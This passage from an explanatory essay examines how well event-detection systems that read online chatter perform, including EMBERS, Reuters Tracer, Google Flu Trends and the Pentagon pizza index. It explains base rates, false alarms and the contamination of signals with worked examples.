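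The evaluation is unusually strong. From November 2012 EMBERS emailed its forecasts as it made them, and analysts at MITRE, an outside research organisation, compiled a list of actual protests from newspapers. The developers couldn't revise a forecast afterwards or choose which protests counted. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give the scores:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
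|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 59% | 94% | 87% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Average lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days |
| Quality of matched forecasts (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The first two rows depend on what counted as a correct forecast. In the 2014 description, a forecast could match a protest if it named the right country, gave a date within seven days of the actual one, and came before the newspaper report. In a country with one protest a day, any forecast would have about 15 protests within range. Each protest could match only one forecast, so the system couldn't score well by sending hundreds of vague ones, but the 87% could still include forecasts with the wrong city or day. The quality score measures those details, giving up to one point each for the date, place, reason and type of protester.

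Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple model that based its forecasts on how often protests had occurred in the past three months. EMBERS beat it by about 0.4 quality points under the loose rule and by 1.0 when the forecast also had to be within 300 km of the protest. The advantage was largest during major unrest. In ordinary months the two did about equally well, so much of the apparent skill in forecasting protests comes from how common protests are.

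Lead time ends when a newspaper reports the protest, so a forecast sent on the day of the protest could still have a lead of one day. This reporting delay can't explain an average lead of nearly ten days. Muthiah and colleagues attribute the long leads largely to planned events, which organisers may announce weeks ahead.

They also tested how the system performed with only one kind of source. The table shows the change compared with using everything:

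| Sources kept | Lead time | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media only | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Everything except social media | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Removing social media made the forecasts earlier and more often right, but the system then caught a third fewer protests. The 79% gain can't be relative to the 87% in the earlier table, because the result would be above 100%. The starting value must have been 56% or lower, but the paper doesn't give it. The directions of the changes still show that tweets and Facebook helped EMBERS find protests that the news sources didn't reveal, while the news and other sources provided most of the advance notice.

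In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. The 2014 paper presents this as a success because EMBERS forecast the growth in protests that month. The system also forecast a clash in Fortaleza the day before 5,000 protesters fought with police there. But the 2016 paper lists the beginning of the same protests among the system's misses. About 68% of EMBERS's forecasts in that period came from the model that looked for announcements. There may have been few announcements before the first protests, since spontaneous protests aren't planned in advance. After those began, people organised the next marches in public.

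Two later misses also involved dates. In early 2015 the developers switched to new software for reading dates and adapted it to Portuguese by translating the Spanish rules. The translated rules worked badly, and EMBERS failed to forecast the size of the protests in Brazil that March, which drew about a million people. In Mexico, protesters had labelled their plans for 1 December 2014 "#1Dmx", a form the system couldn't read. EMBERS forecast a nationwide event for that day but missed the individual cities and the scale.

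The USGS researchers discarded reposts when detecting earthquakes, while EMBERS ignored a protest announcement on Twitter until people had retweeted it at least 20 times. Sharing a call to protest is part of organising the protest, so those retweets help bring about the event they predict.

### Breaking news

Reuters Tracer had to cope with events of every kind. The news agency's parent company built it to find breaking stories on Twitter for journalists, and Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *Reuters Tracer*, describe how it narrowed the stream in a week of August 2017. On an average day it did the following:

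1. It took in about 12 million tweets, some 2% of Twitter, half of them a random sample and half from accounts and search terms that journalists had chosen.
2. It discarded spam, advertisements and chit-chat, which left 2.6 million.
3. It grouped tweets with similar content. Three were enough to start a cluster, and about 625,000 tweets ended up in 16,261 clusters.
4. It scored each cluster for newsworthiness and kept 6,695.

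A program also estimated whether each story was true by tracing its earliest source, checking that source's credibility, and looking for replies such as "this is a hoax". For comparison, Reuters journalists produced 3,360 internal alerts and 255 published stories a day.

Liu and colleagues report that when Tracer labelled a newsworthy three-tweet cluster as true, it was right 98% of the time. But 99% of the newsworthy clusters in the sample were true, so a program that labelled all of them as true would have been right slightly more often. The evaluators also replaced any story whose truth they couldn't determine, which probably made the sample easier. The result shows that stories passing Tracer's earlier filters were mostly real, but it provides no evidence that the truth score could pick out the false ones.

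Among stories of local interest, 91% were true. Of those that Tracer labelled as true when they had only three tweets, 96% were true, so using the label cut the share of false stories by about half. When Tracer labelled a three-tweet cluster as a rumour, it was right 63% of the time, which is useful for warning a journalist but a poor basis for publishing a denial. It flagged only about 65–75% of the clusters about well-known fake stories from the 2016 US election.

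It was harder for Tracer to identify major news than to identify true reports. Its selection of major news had a positive predictive value of 67% and a sensitivity of 59%. Liu and colleagues note that journalists themselves judge similar events differently depending on where they happen, so an explosion in New York is bigger news than one in a war zone.

The paper reports that Tracer beat other news media by 8 to 60 minutes. The researchers took 66 prominent stories from 2015 to 2017 and compared the time of Tracer's first cluster with that of the first report by a major news organisation. Tracer led by an average of 27 minutes on unexpected events, but it was not ahead on expected ones such as election results, which reporters were already waiting for. The researchers chose stories they already knew were real and important, so the comparison measures how early Tracer was when it was right.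 A journalist watching the screen at the time would also have seen thousands of other clusters.

The lead was longest, at 53 minutes, when the first tweet came from a local source such as a fire department, police force or news outlet. Tracer picked up the 2015 San Bernardino shooting from a tweet by the city's fire department. In such cases one informed source had already made a public statement, so Tracer could detect the event by finding that tweet among millions, without a spike in chatter.

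Waiting for more evidence shortened the lead. On the night of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, a witness's tweet set off a cluster at 1:22 a.m., 27 minutes before Reuters issued its own alert at 1:49. Reuters also ran an automatic feed of disaster headlines that required a higher truth score. The story reached that feed at 1:39, which left a lead of 10 minutes. The 17-minute delay seems reasonable for a headline that would go out with no human check. Two Reuters editors said they would write a story from about half of that feed's headlines, well above the one in five that the business had asked for.

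### The first COVID-19 alerts

The early alerts about COVID-19 also came from reading a few informative documents. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies soon spread on Chinese social media. Late that evening, US time, HealthMap's software issued an alert, and ProMED's editors published a request for more information. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses software and experts to scan news in many languages, warned its clients on 31 December. The commission announced 27 cases the same day.

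The online alerts about COVID-19 came a few hours before the official announcement at best. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from both the Wuhan health commission's statement and ProMED's post, and it asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day. The alerts told specialists abroad about the outbreak and gave WHO a second source, but WHO would probably have asked the same questions without them. Nor could anyone tell from the alerts whether the disease was spreading between people, which mattered most for what governments should do. Wuhan's lockdown began more than three weeks later, on 23 January.

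The notices were clearly important even without a baseline, because health officials had written them about patients in their own city's hospitals. That also meant an alert could come only after doctors had noticed unusual cases and officials had written about them.

### Live alerts and patterns found afterwards

In June 2020 Elaine Nsoesie and colleagues suggested that online data might have revealed the Covid-19 outbreak months earlier. They counted cars in satellite images of hospital car parks in Wuhan and examined searches for "cough" and "diarrhoea" on Baidu, China's main search engine. The car counts and the searches both seemed to rise in the late summer and autumn of 2019, well before the first known cases. Critics objected that few of the images were usable, that the satellite's angle and tree shade affected the counts, and that the diarrhoea result depended on the choice of Chinese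 search term.

Such objections are hard to answer when researchers find a pattern after the event, because they already know when and where the outbreak happened and can choose the data, search terms and period with that in mind. Suppose they check 20 search terms, each with an independent 5% chance of an unusual rise in an autumn with no outbreak. The chance that at least one rises is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even honest researchers could mistake a chance rise for an early signal, since a rise in searches for "cough" before an epidemic seems to need no further explanation.

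Researchers also can't count false alarms in such a study unless they apply the same method to other cities and years. Car parks also fill up because of seasonal flu or nearby building work. If the method would have raised an alert in half of all Chinese cities that autumn, the rise in Wuhan would be very weak evidence of an outbreak, even though one did follow. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, closely matched past seasons but then made large errors in live use.

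Testing on later data, as Bondár and colleagues did for earthquakes, removes some of this freedom, and sending forecasts to an outside judge before the event, as EMBERS did, removes most of it. But an early alert doesn't by itself show how much attention the next one deserves. HealthMap, ProMED and BlueDot all issued warnings in December 2019, and people remember those warnings because a pandemic followed. All three also warn about many outbreaks that stay small, so judging their next alert would require knowing the outcomes of all the earlier ones.

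## How often is an alarm true when the event is rare?

Three numbers determine how often an alert is true: the base rate (how often such events happen), the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate (how often the system raises an alert when there is no event). Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

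odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds of the event before the alert. An alert's likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate.

Suppose that, for a given topic, an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours. The system raises an alert in 90% of the hours with an event and in 1% of the hours without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives odds of 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, so about 8.3% of alerts are true.

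Counting hours gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 hours, 100 have an event, and the system raises an alert in 90 of them. The other 99,900 hours produce 999 false alarms. That makes 1,089 alerts, of which 90 (8.3%) are true.

Here, 92% of the alerts are false even though the false alarm rate is 1%, because that rate is a share of the hours without an event, which far outnumber the hours with one. Assuming that only 1% of alerts are false ignores how rare events are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. An alert is still informative, since it raises the probability of an event more than eightyfold. An hour without an alert lowers it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900.

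### Changing the base rate

The same system gives very different results for events that are more or less common:

| Base rate per topic and hour | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

A developer who tests a system on a topic with frequent events can't assume that its alerts will be as reliable on one where events are rarer, even if the sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same.

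When events are rare, better sensitivity hardly raises the share of alerts that are true. If the system in the example caught every event, that share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise the share to 47%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 90%.

The Geological Survey's tweet-based earthquake detector had an even lower false alarm rate. At the moderate setting, it raised two clear false alarms in four months, or about one every 88,000 minutes. It detected a confirmed earthquake only about once every 60 hours, yet 91% of its alerts were true.

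Computer security researchers met this problem early. Intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for signs of an attack, and nearly everything in the logs is harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records and suffers two attacks a day. Each attack affects ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an attack.

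If the system flags every attack record and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two thirds of its alerts are true. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the share falls to 58%. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alerts are true, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in attacks. Chatter systems face the same problem if their operators keep adding topics on which little happens.

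Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the problem persisted more than two decades later, and that people in the field had no clear idea what counts as a low false alarm rate. For rare events, a low rate has to be low compared with the base rate. By that standard, the 1% rate in the example is high, because it is ten times the base rate.

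### Larger spikes

The example treats all alerts alike, but a count far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one that barely crosses it. How much stronger depends on how posts cluster. For the topic that averages 20 posts an hour, suppose an event doubles the average to 40. If people post independently, a count of 50 is about 2.3 million times as probable in an hour with the event as in an ordinary hour. If posts arrive in clumps, so that the variance is five times the mean in both kinds of hour, a count of 50 is only about 13 times as probable.

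With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first ratio gives the event a probability of 99.96%, while the second gives it 1.3%. A system that treats copied posts as independent can therefore be extremely confident on weak evidence. Even the second calculation assumes that every hour is either ordinary or has the event. A joke or a news story could also produce 50 posts, and allowing for that would usually lower the ratio further.

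### What health agencies have measured

Disease surveillance teams have counted how much material they go through to find one real threat. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, looks for foreign health threats with the WHO-led system Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared two selections of EIOS articles, called boards, over two working weeks in July 2023. The officer on duty read a filtered board with 56 sources that the team already used, while an evaluator read a broad board with more than 1,000 sources.

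| | Filtered board | Broad board |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The broad board captured one more signal and captured signals a median of half a day earlier, but it required reading 34,408 more articles. With only 20 signals, chance could easily reverse a difference of one, but the difference in the number of articles is much too large for chance to reverse.

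The four signals missing from both boards came through restricted official channels, and three of them appeared on the broad board only later. The 20 signals are only those the team reported, so if there were others that nobody noticed, both boards' sensitivity was lower than the 75% and 80% in the study. The study also counted a signal as "captured" if one of a board's articles contained it, whether or not an officer spotted it.

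The institute's signals had passed a check against official sources and been judged relevant to Germany, so they were closer to confirmed events than to leads.

The last row of the table, which Martín-Sánchez and colleagues call positive predictive value, divides signals by articles. This differs from the share of alerts that were true, because several articles can report the same outbreak. Suppose a program sorted the 1,138 articles into 150 stories and sent one alert for each. If those stories included all 15 signals, 10% of the alerts would be true, compared with 1.3 signals per 100 articles, even though the team had the same information. Comparing one system's value per article with another's value per alert therefore can't show which system is better.

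What counts as a true alarm matters just as much. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations in Doolo* covers 1,010 reports of possible health threats that Médecins Sans Frontières received in Ethiopia over two years. Staff discarded reports that clearly didn't qualify, verified 168 of the remaining 265 as events, and found that 58 of those events needed a response. The positive predictive value is 63% if one divides verified events by the 265 remaining reports, 17% if one divides them by all 1,010, and 6% if one divides only the events that needed a response by all 1,010. The study reports the 6% figure, which may be somewhat low because staff never assessed the risk of 49 of the verified events.

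These differences make averages across systems hard to interpret. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled studies of disease warning systems and found an average positive predictive value of 36%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 66%. The individual estimates, of which there were fewer than ten, ranged from 6% to 95% and came from clinics and community reports, not online chatter.

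The 36% figure is sensitive to how it is calculated. Leaving out one estimate at a time moves it between 26% and 43%, and a method that gives large datasets more weight yields 87%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a new system's result could easily fall outside it.

The extremes of the range also measure different things. The highest values, 72% to 95%, come from Yemen's early warning system, which counted an alert as true once staff had verified it, even if it was not a confirmed outbreak. A study of asylum seekers in Austria is near the bottom, but Zhang lists its main result as a 6.4% "alert rate", which may not be a predictive value.

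### Shanghai's pneumonia screening

A system that watches for a very rare event may go years without a true alert. *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (Liu, 2026), a China Youth Daily report, describes a system in Shanghai that searches hospital records, not online chatter, for pneumonia that a new disease might have caused. It looks for more than 20 warning signs, such as several members of a household falling ill at about the same time, even if they go to different hospitals. Between October 2025 and September 2026, it identified over 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at more than 400 medical institutions. It flagged about 1,700 of them, and health workers investigated and ruled out all of those.

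The positive predictive value so far is therefore zero, but even a perfect detector would have had no true alerts if no outbreak occurred. Liu names three outbreaks this century that began with unexplained pneumonia: SARS in 2003, bird flu in 2013 and COVID-19 in 2019. That is about one every nine years in the whole of China, so the chance of another in any given year is roughly 11%.

At the current rate, Shanghai would investigate about 15,000 false alarms for each new disease, even if every such disease reached the city and the system always caught it. That is about five a day across more than 400 institutions. Staff get a first laboratory result within 24 hours and finish the initial check in three days on average. Whether this work is justified depends on the benefit of an earlier warning, which the predictive value doesn't measure.

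The 1,700 false alarms don't show whether the system works, because there were no real events for it to detect. A system that flagged the same number of patients at random would have had the same record. The health authorities could learn more by running the system on hospital records from the start of the 2013 outbreak, or by adding invented clusters to the data and counting how many it flags.

### The Pentagon pizza index

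The opposite mistake is to judge a system only by its successes. According to an old theory, pizzerias near the Pentagon get busy before military action because staff are working late. An X account called Pentagon Pizza Report tracks this using Google's estimates of how crowded the restaurants are. Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?* explains that Google makes these estimates from the phone locations of people who have agreed to share them. The estimates are based on how many phones are in a restaurant, so they don't show how many pizzas the Pentagon has ordered.

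On 12 June 2025, at 6:59 p.m. in Washington, the account reported a "HUGE surge" at nearly all the pizzerias nearby. About an hour later, Iranian state television reported explosions in Tehran as Israel attacked. Nine days later, a nearby Papa John's was busy again a few hours before the US bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. After later US strikes on Iran, the television station KGTV used its *Fact or Fiction* segment to check the claim that pizza deliveries had predicted them. The station ruled the claim true and added that the theory had been accurate before.

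A list of hits like this is compatible with a very good index or a useless one. Suppose that there are major military operations on five nights in a year, and that the account reports a surge before four of them. The table shows what those four hits would be worth, depending on the total number of surges:

| Nights with a surge | Hits | Surges before nothing | Likelihood ratio | Share of surges followed by an operation |
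|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 40% |
| 100 | 4 | 96 | 3 | 4% |
| 292 | 4 | 288 | 1 | 1.4% |

In the last row, a surge is just as common on a quiet night as before an operation, so it provides no information. The 1.4% is the base rate, five nights in 365. The only way to tell these rows apart is to count the surges that were not followed by an operation.

At least one such surge came a day before the first famous hit. Israel Hayom (2025) reproduces the account's post from 11 June, which reported a "huge surge" at one pizzeria and increased activity at another. No attack on Iran followed that night. If a surge can also count for the next day, the post could be called an early warning of the attack on the 12th, but more of the surges that happen by chance will also look like hits.

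A supposed warning can also come after the event has started. Daily News' *The Pentagon Pizza Theory explained* (2026) presents a rush at about 2 a.m. on 3 January 2026 as a sign of the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But TVOvermind's *Better Intel Than Politicians* reports that people in Caracas heard explosions at around 1 a.m. Washington time. If both times are right, the rush came after the attack had started and could not have predicted it.

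The two hits in June 2025 also came when an attack was unusually likely. AFP's *Pizza delivery monitor alerts to secret Israel attack* (2025) notes that, the day before the first hit, Washington had announced it was moving some diplomats and their families out of the Middle East. Close to an hour before the attack, the US ambassador in Jerusalem posted that he would be at the embassy all night. Anyone who had read the news could have judged an attack much more likely that week than in an ordinary one, and a fair test would measure how much the pizza data improved on that estimate.

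Ryan Fedasiuk, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told Washingtonian that he wouldn't call the index reliable but that it could be one of many indicators. That seems reasonable, since people who work late plausibly buy food nearby. To measure the index's value, researchers would need Google's figures for every night, including the quiet ones, and would have to decide in advance what counts as a surge, which events count and how soon after a surge they must happen. The account's posts alone wouldn't be enough if it mostly posts when the restaurants look unusually busy or empty.

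### Choosing a base rate

The base rate is often harder to estimate than in the examples so far. Say people start posting about an explosion at a chemical plant. The system's operators could look up how often explosions happen at chemical plants in general, at plants of the same type and age, or at this plant. Each is a reference class, and each may give a different base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 90, an explosion is 31% probable if the base rate is 1 in 200, but 0.4% probable if it is 1 in 20,000.

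The reference class used for the base rate should at least match the claimed event. The rate of explosions anywhere in a city is too high for a claim about one plant, and if the system judges each hour separately, it has to convert a yearly rate to an hourly one.

A narrow class fits the case better but contains fewer events. One solution is to combine it with a broad class. Suppose that events occur in 1 in 1,000 hours across all similar topics, but that this topic has had two in 500 hours, or 1 in 250. The operators could give the broad class the weight of 1,000 hours of data, which means adding one event and 1,000 hours to the topic's own record. The combined rate is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. An alert then has a 15% chance of being true, compared with 8% using the broad class alone and 27% using the narrow one alone. The topic's own record counts for more as it grows. The weight of 1,000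 hours is partly a judgement, but it should be smaller if similar topics differ a lot in their rates.

The likelihood ratio must also fit the class. A burst of posts about Klay Thompson and bricks would be very unusual on an ordinary night, but not after he missed all ten of his shots. A system that used the false alarm rate for ordinary nights would have greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence that he had vandalised houses.

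An analyst can also count the same fact twice. To estimate the chance of an attack on Iran, they could either use nights after an embassy evacuation as the reference class or start from all nights and treat the evacuation as evidence. Doing both would make an attack seem more likely than it is. A landslide detection system would make the same mistake if it used the same rainfall data both to set the base rate and as evidence.

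Giving an unprecedented event a base rate of zero would be a mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, and no evidence could ever make the event credible. If a system has watched a topic for 10,000 hours without an event, a rough upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 in 10,000 per hour. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule instead estimates the rate by adding one imaginary hour with an event and one without, which gives 1 in 10,002. After an alert with a likelihood ratio of 90, the probability of an event is 2.6% using the upper limit and 0.9% using Laplace's estimate.

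Neither rule depends on what the event is, so both would give the same base rate to an explosion at the plant and a landing by aliens. It is usually better to widen the class of events until it includes some that have happened. If this plant has never exploded, the class can include explosions at other plants. For a new respiratory disease, it can include earlier outbreaks of new respiratory diseases, of which China has had three this century.

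Widening the class brings back the problem of choosing which events to count. Shanghai's health authorities could count all three outbreaks, or only the 2013 bird flu, whose first known cases included patients in the city. Counting only the bird flu would lower the base rate to a third of what it is with all three. The problem is harder in computer security. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that defenders may have to estimate the base rate of attacks nobody knows about. Axelsson couldn't find good figures even for ordinary attacks, so he assumed one or two a day.

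When several base rates are defensible, the operators can calculate the probability of the event under each. If every result is below 3%, the choice of base rate makes little difference. If the results range from 0.4% to 31%, as they did for the chemical plant, looking for more evidence will probably help more than continuing to argue about which base rate to use.

The likelihood ratio also determines how common an event must be for an alert to be more likely true than false. With a ratio of 90, the event must happen in more than about one hour in 91, or roughly once every four days. Large fires in a big city might happen that often, but explosions at a single chemical plant are far rarer.

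## What besides the event makes people talk about it?

An operator estimates a system's false alarm rate from past hours when no event occurred. But the rate can change suddenly, because news stories, jokes and website changes also make people post and search. Contamination is on-topic chatter caused by something other than the event. The best-documented case is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches between 2008 and 2015.

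### How Google chose its search terms

The target was a figure that the CDC publishes one to two weeks late: the percentage of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how Google tried to estimate it within a day:

1. Take the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, and calculate each one's weekly share of all searches from 2003 onwards.
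2. Test how well each query alone predicts the CDC figure in each of nine regions. This took 450 million models.
3. Rank the queries, add together the best ones, and keep the number that best predicts data left out of the fitting. That number was 45.
4. Fit one equation for all regions: logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q). P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the 45 queries, and logit is the logarithm of the odds.

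The program needed no medical knowledge, and on 42 later weeks its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

With 50 million candidate queries, some will match the flu data by luck. If one query in a million did, that would be 50 queries, more than the 45 Google kept. Requiring a match in nine regions helps, but all nine have winter at the same time. Searches about high school basketball made the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with flu season. The 81st query was "oscar nominations", and adding it made the estimates much worse.

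The cut-off at 45 excluded both, but some of the remaining queries were not closely tied to flu. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that 42% of the model's search volume was for complications such as pneumonia, and only 8% was for flu symptoms. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned that worry among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could inflate the estimates.

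### A missed pandemic and two years of overestimates

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, known as swine flu, spread through the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Flu Trends showed only 3% of the rise in flu-like illness above its seasonal baseline. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, found that the correlation between Flu Trends and CDC data fell to 0.29 in that first wave, even after they left out two weeks of intense press coverage. People were searching less than expected for bronchitis and pneumonia, and may also use different words when they catch flu outside winter.

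Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 queries, most of which contained the word "flu". The new model had a correlation of 0.95 with the spring wave, but Google had fitted it to that wave. In live use that autumn, it showed about three quarters of the actual rise.

Google Flu Trends' estimates later became too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, count 100 overestimates in the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. In the week starting 13 January 2013, Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

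Some common measures made Flu Trends look better than it was. According to Olson and colleagues, it crossed their epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC data did in the 2012–13 season, but its estimates were already too high. The squared correlation for the season was 0.90 because the estimates rose and fell roughly when flu did, even though the estimated rise was 2.68 times the actual one.

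### Why were the estimates too high?

Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google argue in *Google Disease Trends* that heavy press coverage of flu in 2012–13 made worried people search for it. Searches stayed high all season, but Google had built Flu Trends' existing filter for sudden jumps to handle surges of three to seven days, the usual length of a surge caused by news.

Lazer and colleagues object that press-driven worry can't explain two years of error. In the first week of 2012, well before that coverage, the estimate was already about 65% too high. Few people noticed because flu levels were low, and the error in percentage points was about a fifth of what it was a year later. They add that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic probably received at least as much coverage without causing such large overestimates. That comparison is weak because Google had fitted the rebuilt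 model to data from 2005–06 and the first months of the pandemic, so queries that jumped during those scares would have scored badly and may have been dropped.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine contributed to Flu Trends' errors. In June 2011 Google said it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who looked up flu might then click on a suggested search for flu treatments, and Flu Trends could count both searches. An earlier paper by the same team, *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors. The timing of the changes also fits the errors. But Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether those searches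 were in the model.

Some of the queries were also poor evidence of flu. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), a team that included Flu Trends staff, recomputed the estimates from the original search data. Over 21 weeks from December 2011, the query "rsv", the name of a different winter virus, supplied 24.5% of the signal, compared with 17.5% for "flu symptoms".

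Google's figures for the worst week of 2013 support this explanation. Copeland and colleagues report that retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%. Elastic Net, a method that gives each query its own weight and drops those that add little, would have lowered it to 5.82%, removing 78% of the error, apparently without any adjustment for news coverage. The press may well have made people search more, but a better model would have overestimated much less from the same searches.

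These explanations are compatible. Poor queries and new search suggestions could have kept the estimates too high for two years, with press coverage adding to the error in January 2013. Google then reduced the effect of news-driven spikes and switched to Elastic Net. The next season's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. That was an improvement, but because Google made both changes at once, we can't tell which was responsible. Google closed Flu Trends in August 2015.

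### Other sources of contamination

Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017), in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, write the volume of a search term in a given week as a sum:

x = u + δ + ε

Here u is the searches that illness caused, δ is the searches that had some other systematic cause, and ε is random variation. Sudden increases in δ cause false alarms, but a constant δ does little harm to a counter because it becomes part of the baseline. People call songs "fire" every day, for example, so a fire detector's baseline already includes those posts.

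News coverage often causes spikes in chatter. US searches for measles were ten times higher in early 2015 than at any other time in five years, although measles cases had peaked in 2014 (Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues, 2019, *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*). For some diseases, almost none of the chatter reflects actual cases. The United States had two cases of rabies in 2013, but many more people than that search for it.

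Jokes and figures of speech cause spikes when many people use the same one at once, as they did with Klay Thompson's "bricks". Even a language model that reads the posts may take the joke literally. Hoaxers can also fabricate reports to produce a spike.

Anniversaries prompt posts about past disasters on dates a system can anticipate, but old stories can resurface at any time. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy reappeared online without its original date. Investors thought it was new, and the airline's shares lost about three quarters of their value within minutes. A system can catch some of these cases by looking for the earliest copy of a story.

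Fiction and drills lead people to post the same words they would use about real events. An earthquake drill caused one of the Geological Survey detector's two clear false alarms, and one study found that tweets about zombies correlated with flu. Operators could ignore earthquake posts during a scheduled drill, but they would then miss a real earthquake during it.

Platform changes affect the number of posts or searches even if people's interests stay the same. If a platform's users double, an event of the same size may produce twice as many posts. Dividing by the total corrects for this growth, but not for a new search suggestion, which increases some searches and not others.

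### The New Jersey drone sightings

Attention can also make people report things that were there all along. From mid-November 2024, residents of New Jersey reported mysterious drones in the night sky. The sightings became national news, and reports spread to neighbouring states. On 16 December the FBI and three other federal bodies said in a joint statement that the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips in a few weeks, which had produced about 100 leads worth following up. They had found nothing anomalous, and concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

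Most of the filters described so far would not have removed these reports, because many of the witnesses were sincere, were in the right place, and wrote about lights they had seen themselves. But they were wrong about what the lights were or how unusual they were.

The number of reports equals the number of objects in the sky, times the share that people notice, times the share of those that they report. If news coverage makes people five times as likely to notice an object and four times as likely to report it, reports rise twentyfold with no additional objects in the sky. Extra testing probably raised Germany's campylobacter count in 2011 in the same way.

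A rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean there are more objects, because attention also increases reports. A better check uses data that attention doesn't affect, such as radar or flight records. An FBI official told reporters that the sightings were densest along the approach paths to the busy airports around New York, as one would expect if people were noticing ordinary planes.

Some of the drones people reported over New Jersey were real. In January 2025 the White House said that the Federal Aviation Administration had authorised many of them for research and other purposes, and there was very little support for the claim that an unknown fleet had arrived. A system would need to know how many drones normally fly there at night before it could infer anything unusual from the sightings.

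### Separating illness from worry

One remedy is to count only posts by or about people who are ill. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, built a system with three filters. The first kept tweets about health, the second kept those about flu, and the last separated infection ("I have the flu") from awareness ("I hope I don't get the flu"). People labelled 11,990 tweets from earlier seasons to train the last two filters. The system then divided the number of infection tweets by the total number of tweets.

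The researchers built the system before the 2012–13 season, which was Flu Trends' worst. Its weekly counts had a correlation of 0.93 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for a simple count of flu keywords. In a blind test on local data, New York City's health department found correlations of 0.88 for the system and 0.72 for keywords. The paper reports a 45% reduction in average error, but its figures, 0.0102 for keywords and 0.0046 for infection tweets, imply 55%.

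The filters helped most when flu was in the news. Keyword counts jumped after a CDC press release in December 2012 and a press conference about bird flu in China the following April, while tweets reporting infections rose slightly or not at all. In the 13 weeks when flu levels changed most, the system got the direction of the change right 11 times, compared with six for keyword counts.

Part of the high correlation comes from the shape of a flu season, since any curve that peaks in midwinter will match it fairly well. After Broniatowski and colleagues removed the seasonal trend, the correlations were 0.82 for infection tweets and 0.78 for keywords. That difference could be due to chance.

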